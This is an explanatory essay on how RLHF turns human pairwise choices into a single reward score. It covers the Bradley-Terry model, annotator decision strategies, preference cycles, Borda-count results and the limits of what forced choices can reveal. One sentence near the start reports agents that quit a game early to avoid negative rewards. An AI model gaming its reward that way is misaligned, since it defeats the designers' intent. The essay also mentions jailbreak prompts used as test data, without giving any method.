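# Human decisions as multi-strategy processes in preference learning, and what a single reward score may miss

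## How comparisons become one reward score, and what a decision strategy is

Preference learning means inferring what people want from the choices they make between alternatives. Developers of language models rely on it because nobody knows how to write a formula for what makes an answer good. Instead, people, usually called annotators, compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a score, and the developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

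Giving each response a single reward score is a strong simplification. An answer can be accurate but long-winded, or brief but incomplete, and the annotator has to choose despite these mixed qualities. Psychologists have described several strategies for making such choices. A person might weigh every quality, go by the most important one, count the points in each answer's favour, or use different strategies at different times. Whether a single score can represent these choices depends on how the score is computed and which strategy the annotator used.

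### From a choice to a score

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand, which can lead to behavior the designer didn't intend. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. The alternative is to infer the goal from comparisons, an approach the survey traces to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. The name RLHF appeared about a decade later.

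The process starts with a prompt and two responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes asking two chatbots in February 2025 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote tidy rhyming couplets, and the other wrote a looser poem with a joke about a three-second memory. There is no reference answer for which poem is better, so a human judgment is useful here. An annotator picks one, and the reward model typically receives only that pick, not the reasons for it.

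To turn picks into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams. It ties the chance that a person prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, which means A should win about 73 out of 100 such comparisons. Equal scores give 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so the scale has no natural zero and nobody can tell from a score of 2 alone whether a response is good.

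Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. For each comparison, it computes a loss, −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response), using the natural logarithm. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training then adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss, which is the same as maximizing the likelihood of the choices. Each comparison pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's, and the push is larger when the choice was less likely under the current scores. Here it is 0.27 for a pick of A and 0.73 for a pick of B. With 73 picks for A and 27 for B, the pushes cancel at a gap of about 1. The gap therefore measures how lopsided the choices were, not how much better anyone thought A was.

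In practice there are almost never a hundred picks for one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that used the same formula to rank 130 models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 matches per model on average. A typical reward-modelling dataset contains each response in just one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model computes the score from features of the text, and what it learns from one pair carries over to similar ones. The 73% is then a kind of average over many pairs, prompts and, usually, annotators.

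The last step is to train the language model. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores become unreliable on text unlike its training data. People don't need to look at the individual responses at this stage. Kaufmann and colleagues see a practical advantage in keeping the reward model separate, because developers can test it on its own and then apply it to any number of unlabelled examples. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. One of these, direct preference optimization, still uses the Bradley-Terry formula in its loss.

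### What the formula takes for granted

Sun and colleagues describe one set of assumptions about annotators under which the formula holds. Each response has a fixed utility, given the prompt. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks the response that seems higher, with no randomness in the choice. The differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. The 27 picks for B then come from 27 people whose biases favour B. Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula also follows from a very different account of people, in which the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random, so a single person who faced the pair a hundred times would pick B about 27 times.

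They also argue that the formula is unnecessary, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to find the best one, and an ordinary classifier can learn to do that. This is right when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several responses. It is less clearly right when training balances the score against a drift penalty, because the size of the gaps between scores then affects how far the language model moves. In either case, their alternative still gives each response one number, so the single score is a more basic assumption than the Bradley-Terry curve.

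The usual justification for that deeper commitment is a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If a person's preferences meet a few conditions, one utility function can represent them. The conditions include completeness (the person can compare any two options) and transitivity (preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C). The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF: preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can become intransitive when the options are complex. Lambert similarly writes that preference modelling at best "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". These are reasons for suspicion more than measurements. A violated condition might harm a reward model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how often the violation occurs and on which responses.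 Completeness and transitivity are also enough to rank a finite set of responses, without the theorem's other conditions.

In 2025 and 2026, developers also used training signals other than scores from human comparisons. Where a task had a checkable result, they used automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a final answer matches the known one. They also used rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model marks one by one. Comparison-trained reward models remained most useful where neither fits easily, as with tone, helpfulness and poetry. Rubrics usually still lead to a single score, because training needs a number. Developers typically add up the marks with weights attached, which imposes one particular way of deciding.

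### Ways of deciding between responses

A decision strategy is the procedure by which a person gets from the features of the options to a choice. Suppose an annotator cares most about accuracy, then completeness, then brevity, and would mark three responses to a question like this, out of 10:

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 7 |

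Under weighted adding, the annotator multiplies each mark by a weight for the importance of its criterion and adds the results. Bhatia (2015) writes the total for option i in *Choice Rules and Accumulator Networks* as U_i = Σ_j w_j x_ij, where x_ij is the option's value on criterion j and w_j is that criterion's weight. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, response A gets 62, B gets 73 and C gets 58, so the annotator chooses B. Much of the literature treats weighted adding as the rational benchmark.

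Tallying is cruder. The annotator counts the criteria on which each response is best and takes the one with the most. C is best on completeness and brevity, A on accuracy, B on nothing. C wins, and the response that weighted adding put first comes last. (Adding up the raw marks with equal weights is a different rule, though writers sometimes run the two together. It gives B 21 points against 19 for C and 16 for A.)

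An annotator who follows a lexicographic rule compares accuracy first and considers completeness only if A and B tie on accuracy. A is one point more accurate, so it wins. In a common variant, the lexicographic semiorder, the annotator treats small differences as ties. If one point of accuracy counts as a tie, the annotator compares A and B on completeness, and B wins.

Take-the-best is a special case of the lexicographic rule. Wichary and Smolen (2016), in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, define it for two options with yes-or-no features. If a mark of 5 or more counts as a yes, A and B are both accurate but only B is complete, so the annotator picks B without looking at brevity. The rule began as a theory of inference, for questions with a right answer, such as which of two cities is larger. People answering these questions order the features by how reliably each indicates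 the answer. A choice between poems has no right answer, so Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, order the features by how much the individual cares about them.

Under elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, the annotator takes one criterion at a time and rejects every response that falls below its cut-off, until one response is left. If the cut-offs are 5 for accuracy, 5 for completeness and 7 for brevity, starting with accuracy removes C, then completeness removes A, and B remains. Starting with brevity removes both A and B and leaves C. In Tversky's version the order is partly random, with important criteria more likely to come early, so the same person with the same values can choose different responses on different occasions.

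An annotator can also use thresholds without a sequence. They might reject any response with an accuracy below 5, whatever its other merits, or treat 8 as accurate enough and pick the shortest response that scores at least 8. The first rule rejects neither A nor B. A threshold alone often doesn't settle the choice, so the annotator needs another rule as well.

Weighted adding leads to B, tallying to C and the lexicographic rule to A, all from the same table and priorities. Researchers use such differences in experiments. The experiment in *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task* included a screen of three washing machines on which weighted adding, tallying and take-the-best each lead to a different purchase.

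All of these except weighted adding are heuristics, meaning that they ignore part of the available information. Bhatia lists three ways to simplify a decision: looking at fewer criteria, simplifying the weights, and noting only which option is best on a criterion and not by how much. Tallying uses the last two, and the lexicographic rule uses the first and the last. For reward models, it matters more whether a strategy is compensatory. Weighted adding is compensatory because B's completeness makes up for its slightly lower accuracy. The lexicographic rule is non-compensatory because once A is ahead on accuracy, B cannot win however complete it is. This distinction is not strict, since Wichary and Smolen cite a result by Martignon and Hoffrage that take-the-best makes the same choices as weighted adding if the weights are steep enough. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 on yes-or-no features are steep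 enough, because a yes on accuracy then outweighs a yes on both of the others.

### What "several strategies" can mean

Someone who objects to single-score reward models because human judgment is more complicated than a single score could be making any of three different claims.

One possibility is that people care about several criteria and trade them off at fixed rates. This is surely true of many judgments, and a single score can represent them. The annotator with weights of 5, 3 and 2 has several criteria but one strategy, and the weighted sum is the score. The score doesn't show how much each criterion contributed, so a reader can't tell whether a 73 came from accuracy or length. But the reward model can still predict the choice if it has trained on enough comparisons to learn the weights.

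Another claim is that people follow one shortcut rule. Whether a single score can represent their choices then depends on the rule. A score can reproduce the lexicographic ranking of the three responses if their marks are read as the digits of a number: 934 for A, 876 for B, 487 for C. But one point of accuracy then has to outweigh all the other marks combined, and in practice a reward model that has learned smooth trade-offs from limited data will tend to get close cases wrong. The strict rule also gives the same choice however small the gap, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model a smaller gap makes choices more divided. Tallying and semiorders are harder to represent because they compare responses with each other, and for some sets of responses this produces cycles, which no single score can represent.

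The remaining claim is that people switch between rules. Suppose an annotator judges by accuracy alone 60% of the time and by tallying the other 40%. If accuracy always favours A over C and tallying always favours C, the annotator picks A 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model converts that 60% into a reward gap of about 0.4, similar to the gap it would assign to two responses of nearly equal quality. But the annotator had a clear preference in every comparison, and the gap is small only because the two rules favour different responses.

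How much harm this does depends on what makes annotators switch strategies. A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so if annotators go by accuracy on medical questions and tally on travel tips, it can in principle learn a different scoring for each. If the switch depends on the rival response, as when two answers are similarly accurate and the annotator moves on to brevity, the model can't capture it, because it scores each response without reference to the other. If the cause is tiredness or a deadline, an ordinary dataset doesn't record it. All three kinds of trigger are plausible. Pachur (2022) notes that people decide differently depending on how many alternatives there are, what they are like, and whether the question asks for a rating or a choice. Wichary and Smolen's review adds time pressure, mood and emotional arousal.

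### One person switching, or many people disagreeing

In that example, one person switched between strategies. A hundred annotators who never switch would produce the same 60 to 40 split between A and C if 60 of them always went by accuracy and 40 always tallied. Without the annotators' names, the two datasets look the same. A third dataset would also look the same if everyone added up weighted marks, found A slightly better, and made a lot of mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model roughly assumes this third case. Sun and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the model's derivation, where the randomness could come from differences between annotators or from within each comparison.

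Disagreement between people and switching within a person call for different remedies. Disagreement raises the question of whose preferences should count, and a developer can respond by training a separate reward model for each group or user. Separate models don't remove switching within a person, because a model trained only on one user's choices would still have to represent two rules with one score. Hiring more annotators wouldn't help either, since each new annotator would use the same mixture of rules.

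Telling the cases apart requires data that record who made each choice, with enough choices from each person to show a pattern. A dataset with one comparison per response and no annotator labels lacks this information, but experiments can provide it. Banavar and Bansak had each participant make 30 choices on each of three political topics, and for most participants, the rule that best matched their choices changed between topics. This variation within a person is fairly tractable, since a reward model could pick up the topic from the prompt. However, Banavar and Bansak infer the rule from the choices and, as they acknowledge, different rules can predict the same choices, as take-the-best and steeply weighted adding do.

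## Theory: which ways of choosing a single score can represent

Even if a developer knew exactly how often annotators prefer each response in a set to each of the others, there might be no scores that agree with those results. At a minimum, response A should score higher than response B whenever people pick A over B more than half the time. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that for a finite set of responses with no exact ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. In the simplest cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

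Scores for that cycle would need r_A > r_B, r_B > r_C and r_C > r_A, which no three numbers satisfy. If there is no cycle, scores can always be assigned. A walk that starts at any response and keeps moving to one that beats the current one can never return to a response it has visited, so in a finite set it must end at a response that beats all the others. That response gets the highest score, and the same procedure is repeated with the rest. Liu and colleagues also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every group of three is enough. Having no cycle is therefore the same as majority preferences being transitive.

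The core of this already appears in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), which notes that transitivity is necessary for a numerical scale, and sufficient when the options are finite or countable. Tversky was writing about individuals who sometimes change their answer when shown the same pair again, and counted X as preferred to Y if the person chose X more than half the time. This result uses only these percentages, so it applies equally to one annotator who switches between rules and to a crowd whose members disagree.

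A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent. In the Condorcet paradox, a third of people rank three responses A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses and found a cycle in about 6% of them.

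Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three labelers rank the responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They take this to show that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the proof supports a weaker conclusion. In their model, each response has a weight within fixed bounds, and labelers build their rankings by drawing responses one at a time, with heavier responses more likely to come early. With thousands of responses, many have nearly equal weights, and a single cycle among these near-ties is enough to satisfy the theorem. Under the same model, the chance that a random labeler ranks response i above response j is λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), where λ is the weight, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. So if the weights differ and the set of responses is fixed, a large enough panel of labelers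 would have no cycles. The theorem is about small panels, and it doesn't show that the wider population's preferences are cyclic.

### Lexicographic rules

An annotator who chooses by accuracy and uses brevity only to break ties never produces a cycle, and a single score can reproduce every choice. If both are marked in whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score can be 100 × accuracy + brevity, though any multiplier above 10 would work. Finer accuracy marks require a larger multiplier, which must be above 20 for half marks and above 100 for tenths of a mark.

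Mandler (2020) proves in *The lexicographic method in preference theory* that applying complete and transitive criteria in order always gives a complete and transitive preference, so comparing responses on accuracy first and using brevity to break ties produces no cycles. But the economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that no score can represent this preference if accuracy and brevity can take any value on a continuous scale, however large the multiplier on accuracy. Suppose such a score existed. At each level of accuracy, the briefest response would score higher than the longest, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different levels of accuracy could not overlap, because the longest response at a higher accuracy must outscore the briefest at a lower one. Every gap contains a fraction, so each level of accuracy would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible, because a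 continuous scale has uncountably many levels and there are only countably many fractions.

This impossibility has little direct bearing on language models. A response is a finite string from a finite vocabulary, so the possible responses are countable, and transitivity is enough for a single score to represent the preferences. Such a steep function is still difficult to learn, especially when accuracy is hard to judge from the text.

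The Bradley-Terry model adds a further difficulty because it has to match how often each response wins, as well as which one wins more often. Suppose the annotator follows the accuracy-first rule but slips one time in ten. Among three responses, the better one then wins 90% of the time in every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, a 90% win rate means a score gap of about 2.2. If the first response is 2.2 ahead of the second, and the second is 2.2 ahead of the third, the first should beat the third almost 99% of the time. Fitting the model to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair gives a compromise of 84% for the two neighbouring pairs and 96% for the first against the third. The fitted model ranks the responses correctly but gets every win rate somewhat wrong, even though the annotator used only one rule.

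### Rules that produce cycles

Tallying can fail more seriously. Take three responses with these marks:

| Response | Accuracy | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

An annotator who counts criteria prefers A to B, because A is better on accuracy and completeness. B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on completeness and brevity. This cycle is the Condorcet paradox again, with three criteria in place of the three groups of voters. Tallying doesn't always produce a cycle. For example, a response that is better than another on every criterion also wins the count. But an annotator can produce a cycle by following the rule exactly, without being careless or changing their mind.

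The lexicographic semiorder can do the same with two criteria. Suppose the annotator picks the more accurate response if the accuracy scores differ by more than one point, and otherwise picks the briefer one. Response D scores 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, E scores 2 and 2, and F scores 1 and 3. D and E are within a point on accuracy, so E wins because it is briefer. F beats E for the same reason. But D is two points more accurate than F, so D beats F. Tversky gives a similar example, in which an employer cares most about intelligence but treats test scores within three points as equal and then chooses by experience. Treating close scores as equal is sensible when the scores are unreliable. An annotator who cannot tell whether an answer deserves a 7 or an 8 for accuracy has the same reason to ignore the difference.

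Tversky shows that such cycles can arise even when a rule discards no information. In Tversky's additive difference model, a person compares two options one criterion at a time, converts each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. With three or more criteria, the choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference behind it, measured on the person's own scale for that criterion. Otherwise, some possible options produce a cycle.

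If advantages are proportional to the differences in marks and all the criteria count equally, responses A, B and C tie, because each has six marks in total. Now suppose that large differences matter disproportionately, so that a difference of 2 counts as 4 and a difference of 1 counts as 1. A's advantages over B on accuracy and completeness count as 1 each, but B's advantage on brevity counts as 4, so B wins. By the same arithmetic, C beats B and A beats C. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the one under tallying, even though the annotator has used every mark and traded every criterion against the others.

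A reward model scores each response separately, whereas people can compare two responses criterion by criterion. Tversky argues that the second procedure is often easier for people. Judging which of two candidates is more intelligent is simpler than judging how one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability combine, and people can cancel out differences that are nearly equal. Tversky expected people to evaluate options separately when they see them one after the other, and to compare them by criterion when the display is organised that way. Annotators usually have both responses in front of them, so they can at least compare them by criterion. Whether people actually produce cycles is a question for experiments.

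Cycles were an early objection to utility theory. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility, which requires transitivity, could not describe individuals' preferences even approximately in many economic situations. How bad the approximation is depends on how common cycles are. Within a cycle of three, any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. Bradley-Terry training on equal numbers of each pair gives all three responses the same score, because each wins one of its two comparisons. The model then predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair, although the annotator always chooses the same response. If the dataset contained no comparisons of A with C, the fitted scores for the tallying annotator would put A first, B second and C last, and the data would contain no sign of the cycle.

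### Switching between rules without a cycle

An annotator who switches between rules can be hard to represent with a single score even if no cycle appears. Suppose the annotator uses one rule 70% of the time, which ranks three responses in the order X, Y, Z, and another rule 30% of the time, which ranks them Z, X, Y. The annotator applies the chosen rule correctly in 90% of comparisons.

Both rules rank X above Y, so X wins 90% of the time. Only the first rule ranks Y above Z, so Y beats Z when the annotator applies the first rule correctly (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) or makes a mistake with the second (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03), which adds up to 66%. By the same calculation, X beats Z 66% of the time. The last column below shows the best Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of each pair.

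| Comparison | First rule picks | Second rule picks | Actual win rate | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X | X wins 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Y against Z | Y | Z | Y wins 0.66 | 0.53 |
| X against Z | X | Z | X wins 0.66 | 0.79 |

The majorities are transitive, and the fitted scores rank the responses correctly, at about 1.33 for X, 0.12 for Y and 0 for Z. But the predicted preference strengths are wrong by 13 percentage points in each pair. The annotator picks Y over Z about two times in three, yet the model scores them nearly equally because the scores also have to fit the comparisons with X, where Y does much worse than Z.

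Replacing the logistic curve with another wouldn't solve this. Tversky points out that any model in which the probability of a choice rises with the difference between two scores must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires X to beat Z at least as often as the larger of the other two rates, here 90%. The actual rate is 66%, so every model of this form fails, including the one with normally distributed noise. A larger network wouldn't help either. The table gives each response its own score without using a network to compute it from the text, so these scores are already the best available.

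These errors are harmless if a developer only keeps the highest-scoring response, which is still X, but they matter in training with a drift penalty. The direct comparisons of Y with Z, taken alone, imply a gap of about 0.66, more than five times the fitted one. The training would therefore favour Y over Z less than those comparisons justify.

If an annotator uses two rules, each transitive and followed equally reliably, the majority choice on every pair agrees with the rule used more often, so the majority choices cannot form a cycle. With three rules, they can. Suppose an annotator compares responses by accuracy, completeness or brevity, picking one criterion at random each time, and the three criteria rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A single score could represent any one of these rules perfectly.

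### What the fitted score measures

Training produces a score even when no score can match the choices exactly. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that score measures in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They call anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. Examples include the annotator's identity, when a dataset pools many people, and the day of the week, if it affects people's answers. They also include multiple objectives and irrational or noisy decisions. The rule an annotator is using fits the definition too.

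Their main theorem says that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other responses in the set, taken over all the hidden contexts. In the example with two rules, X wins 78% of its comparisons on average, Y wins 38% and Z wins 34%, and the fitted scores rank them in the same order. The score therefore reflects how often a response beats the others it was compared with in the data, although differences in score are not proportional to differences in win rate.

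The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and unlimited data. It also assumes that training can give each response any score, with a small penalty on large scores so that there is always a unique solution. Real reward models meet these conditions only loosely, since a response that appears in a single comparison has no win rate to average. The Borda count is therefore best read as the target that training approaches under ideal conditions.

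Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in a small simulation. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility was the number itself. Above 0.8, it was either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, so larger numbers still had higher utility on average. But an option above 0.8 won only half its comparisons with the safer options below 0.8, and the learned scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the average utility.

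This happens because a comparison records which option won, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say 80% of users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, losing 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. The average benefit is positive, at 1.2 units, but the information loses 80% of its comparisons and so gets the lower score. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't claim that average utility is always the better guide, since following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

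They also show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, independently, then under mild conditions the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility. Ordinary slips of attention might roughly fit this description. Switching between rules usually doesn't, because it raises some responses and lowers others. For example, a long, accurate answer gains when the annotator goes by accuracy and loses when the annotator goes by brevity. It is also less clear what the average utility would be for a single person who switches, since someone who decides by counting criteria may have no strength of preference to average.

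An experiment in the same paper comes close to a strategy mixture in real data. It used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half the comparisons and the less harmful response in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the combined model in 25.1%. On ordinary prompts, the combined model scored the more helpful response higher 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model.

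So mixing two rules without recording which one applied produced a reward model noticeably worse at rejecting harmful answers than a model trained on one of the two halves alone. The result is consistent with the Borda theorem, but many other ways of combining the halves would also give results between those of the two separate models. The mixture was also unusually clean, because the annotators were following separate instructions.

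### The effect of which responses people compare

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with, so the choice of pairs can change the ranking. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to data in which some responses appear more often than others. The Borda count then becomes the chance of being preferred to another response drawn from the distribution that produced the data. They prove the extended theorem for direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model, and note that similar conclusions hold for RLHF.

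For the annotator with two rules, unequal numbers of comparisons can reverse the fitted ranking of Y and Z. Suppose the language model that writes the candidates produces X more often than the others, so the dataset has 200 comparisons of X with Y, 200 of X with Z, and only 100 of Y with Z. Y wins about 20 of its comparisons with X and 66 of those with Z, or 86 out of 300. Z wins 68 against X and 34 against Y, or 102 out of 300. Z now gets the higher score, and the fitted model predicts that Y beats Z only 45% of the time, although the annotator still picks Y 66% of the time. By the transitivity theorem, some scores get every majority right, but this training procedure doesn't find them, and more data in the same proportions wouldn't help.

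In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two kinds of users disagree about two responses, and raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two. The reversal is less concerning because the first two are almost tied, with the second winning 50.2% of their comparisons under the assumed utilities. In another of their examples, equal numbers of users strongly want long summaries, strongly want short ones, and slightly prefer medium ones. Training ranks the medium summary first, although its average utility is the lowest. The margin is again small, as the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. A developer who always takes the highest score would still get medium summaries every time, but for one who uses a strong drift penalty, the small margin would have little effect.

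*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that direct preference optimization reaches the same solution under every sampling scheme only if the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shirali and colleagues prove that even when each group of users follows the model exactly, a single Bradley-Terry model may be unable to represent the groups together. The proofs don't establish how much sampling changes the solution in ordinary datasets, which depends on how far people's choices are from the model and how uneven the sampling is.

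### A single score need not be a weighted sum

A reward model outputs a single score, but that score doesn't have to be a weighted sum, with a fixed number of points for each unit of accuracy or brevity. Some objections to reward models assume that it does. This was true of early versions. Sun and colleagues recount that statisticians in the 1970s extended the Bradley-Terry model by computing each competitor's score as a linear combination of its known features. Modern reward models use neural networks that take the prompt and the whole response as input, and they can apply thresholds, exceptions and interactions between criteria when computing the score.

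Suppose an annotator rejects any response with an accuracy below 5 and chooses the briefest of the rest. They prefer a response with 5 for accuracy and 2 for brevity to one with 4 and 9, because the second fails the threshold. A weighted sum gives the same result only if a point of accuracy is worth more than seven points of brevity. But the annotator also prefers a response with 5 for accuracy and 4 for brevity to one with 9 and 2, since both pass and the first is briefer. This requires a point of accuracy to be worth less than half a point of brevity, so no positive weights satisfy both requirements. A single score can still represent the rule if it is the brevity mark plus 100 for any response with an accuracy of at least 5. The four responses then score 102, 9, 104 and 102, which matches both of the annotator's choices.

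The rule is non-compensatory, since no amount of brevity can make up for inaccuracy, but a single score can represent it exactly. A single score can also represent interactions. For example, a joke can raise the score of a poem and lower the score of a medical answer, because the network takes the prompt as input. Evidence that people use thresholds, or weigh a criterion differently for different kinds of questions, is therefore evidence against linear scores but not against single scores in general.

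Representing a rule is easier than learning it. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model's predictions approach the true choice probabilities as the data grow, provided that a true reward function exists and is smooth enough. Such smoothness assumptions exclude sharp thresholds, although a steep slope can approximate one. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of features increases. In their bound, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−k/(k+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of features that describe each response, and k depends on the smoothness of the problem. With k = 4 and d = 1,000, the exponent is about −0.004, so even a million times more data would reduce this part of the bound by only about 5%. Networks may learn much faster than a worst-case bound suggests, but the theorem does not guarantee that a developer's dataset is large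 enough to reveal a threshold.

Even a flexible neural network cannot represent a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, if it scores each response separately. A's score would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Representing a cycle requires a model that takes both responses as input together, and such a model no longer gives each response its own score.

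## Theory: what forced choices cannot reveal

A single score can match every choice in a dataset without showing how people made those choices. Suppose an annotator has two rules, one that ranks three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst and one that ranks them Z, Y, X, and uses each rule half the time. Because the rankings are exact opposites, each response beats each of the others 50% of the time over many comparisons. A second annotator who switches evenly between Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y produces the same 50–50 splits, and so does a third who chooses at random. A developer who sees only these pairwise choices cannot tell the three annotators apart, even with unlimited data.

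Their choices differ when they pick the best of the three responses X, Y and Z. The first annotator picks X or Z and never Y, the second picks Y or Z and never X, and the random chooser picks each response a third of the time. Full rankings would also distinguish the two mixtures.

First choices among four responses can also fail to show which rankings a person uses. Suppose one person switches equally between the rankings ABCD and BADC, and another switches equally between ABDC and BACD. Both rank A first half the time and B first half the time, and both prefer C to D half the time. Their first choices have the same frequencies whichever of the four responses are offered. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) shows that such pairs of rankings make it impossible to recover the underlying set uniquely, and that they are likely to occur even among random rankings. Larger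 choice sets also help only if people keep the same rules when more responses appear. Pachur's observation about the number of alternatives gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### Hidden types of annotator

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, proved a similar result for a population with differing preferences. In their model, each annotator scores responses by a weighted sum of known features, chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, and supplies one comparison. If half the annotators have weights β and the other half have −β, every pair splits 50–50 whatever β is, so the comparisons cannot reveal β.

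Suppose length is the only feature, and the responses are short, medium and long, one unit apart. With weights of 2 and −2, people who like length pick the long response over the medium one 88% of the time, and people who dislike it do so 12% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 50%, and it would also be 50% with weights of 5 and −5, or if nobody cared about length. When people choose among all three, they pick the medium response 12% of the time with weights of 2 and −2, under 1% of the time with 5 and −5, and a third of the time if nobody cares about length.

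Fox and colleagues published the general version, a theorem in econometrics, in 2012. With infinitely many people, one choice each among three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. The options must vary enough in their features, and the options people see must not depend on their weights. The theorem assumes that everyone adds up weighted features, so it can separate people with different values but doesn't cover people who tally or follow a lexicographic rule.

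Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who chose between phrases describing character traits. With one choice among three phrases per user, their method's accuracy was 58% for each of the opposite types, up from 52% and 55% with pairs, and 63% for the third type, down from 65%. Models trained with the true types labelled reached 71% to 77%, so most of the gap remained even for the opposite types. Many varied pairs from the same annotator would also identify that annotator's weights, but the number needed grows with the number of features.

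Shirali and colleagues prove that the same lack of information prevents any method from learning the average reward across users from anonymous comparisons. Replacing Bradley-Terry training would therefore not be enough to close the gap between the Borda count and average utility.

### Noise, lasting disagreement and hidden ties

A 50–50 split can also mean that everyone saw a tie and picked at random because the form required an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider this possibility alongside noise and lasting disagreement between annotators. They prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the net preference for one response. Given the same choices, the amount of lasting disagreement and the share of hidden ties could each be anything from none to the maximum.

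Asking annotators the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement between them. If half always prefer A and half always prefer B, two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, but each annotator gives the same answer both times. If every annotator is equally likely to pick A or B each time, the disagreement rates between annotators and within one annotator are both 50%. In general, the gap between the two rates is half of what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement, the variance between annotators in their average answer. Letting annotators abstain reveals ties. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 anonymous labels per pair, plus a small set of repeats and abstentions. Ordinary datasets have one label per pair, so for them this approach is realistic only on a small calibration sample.

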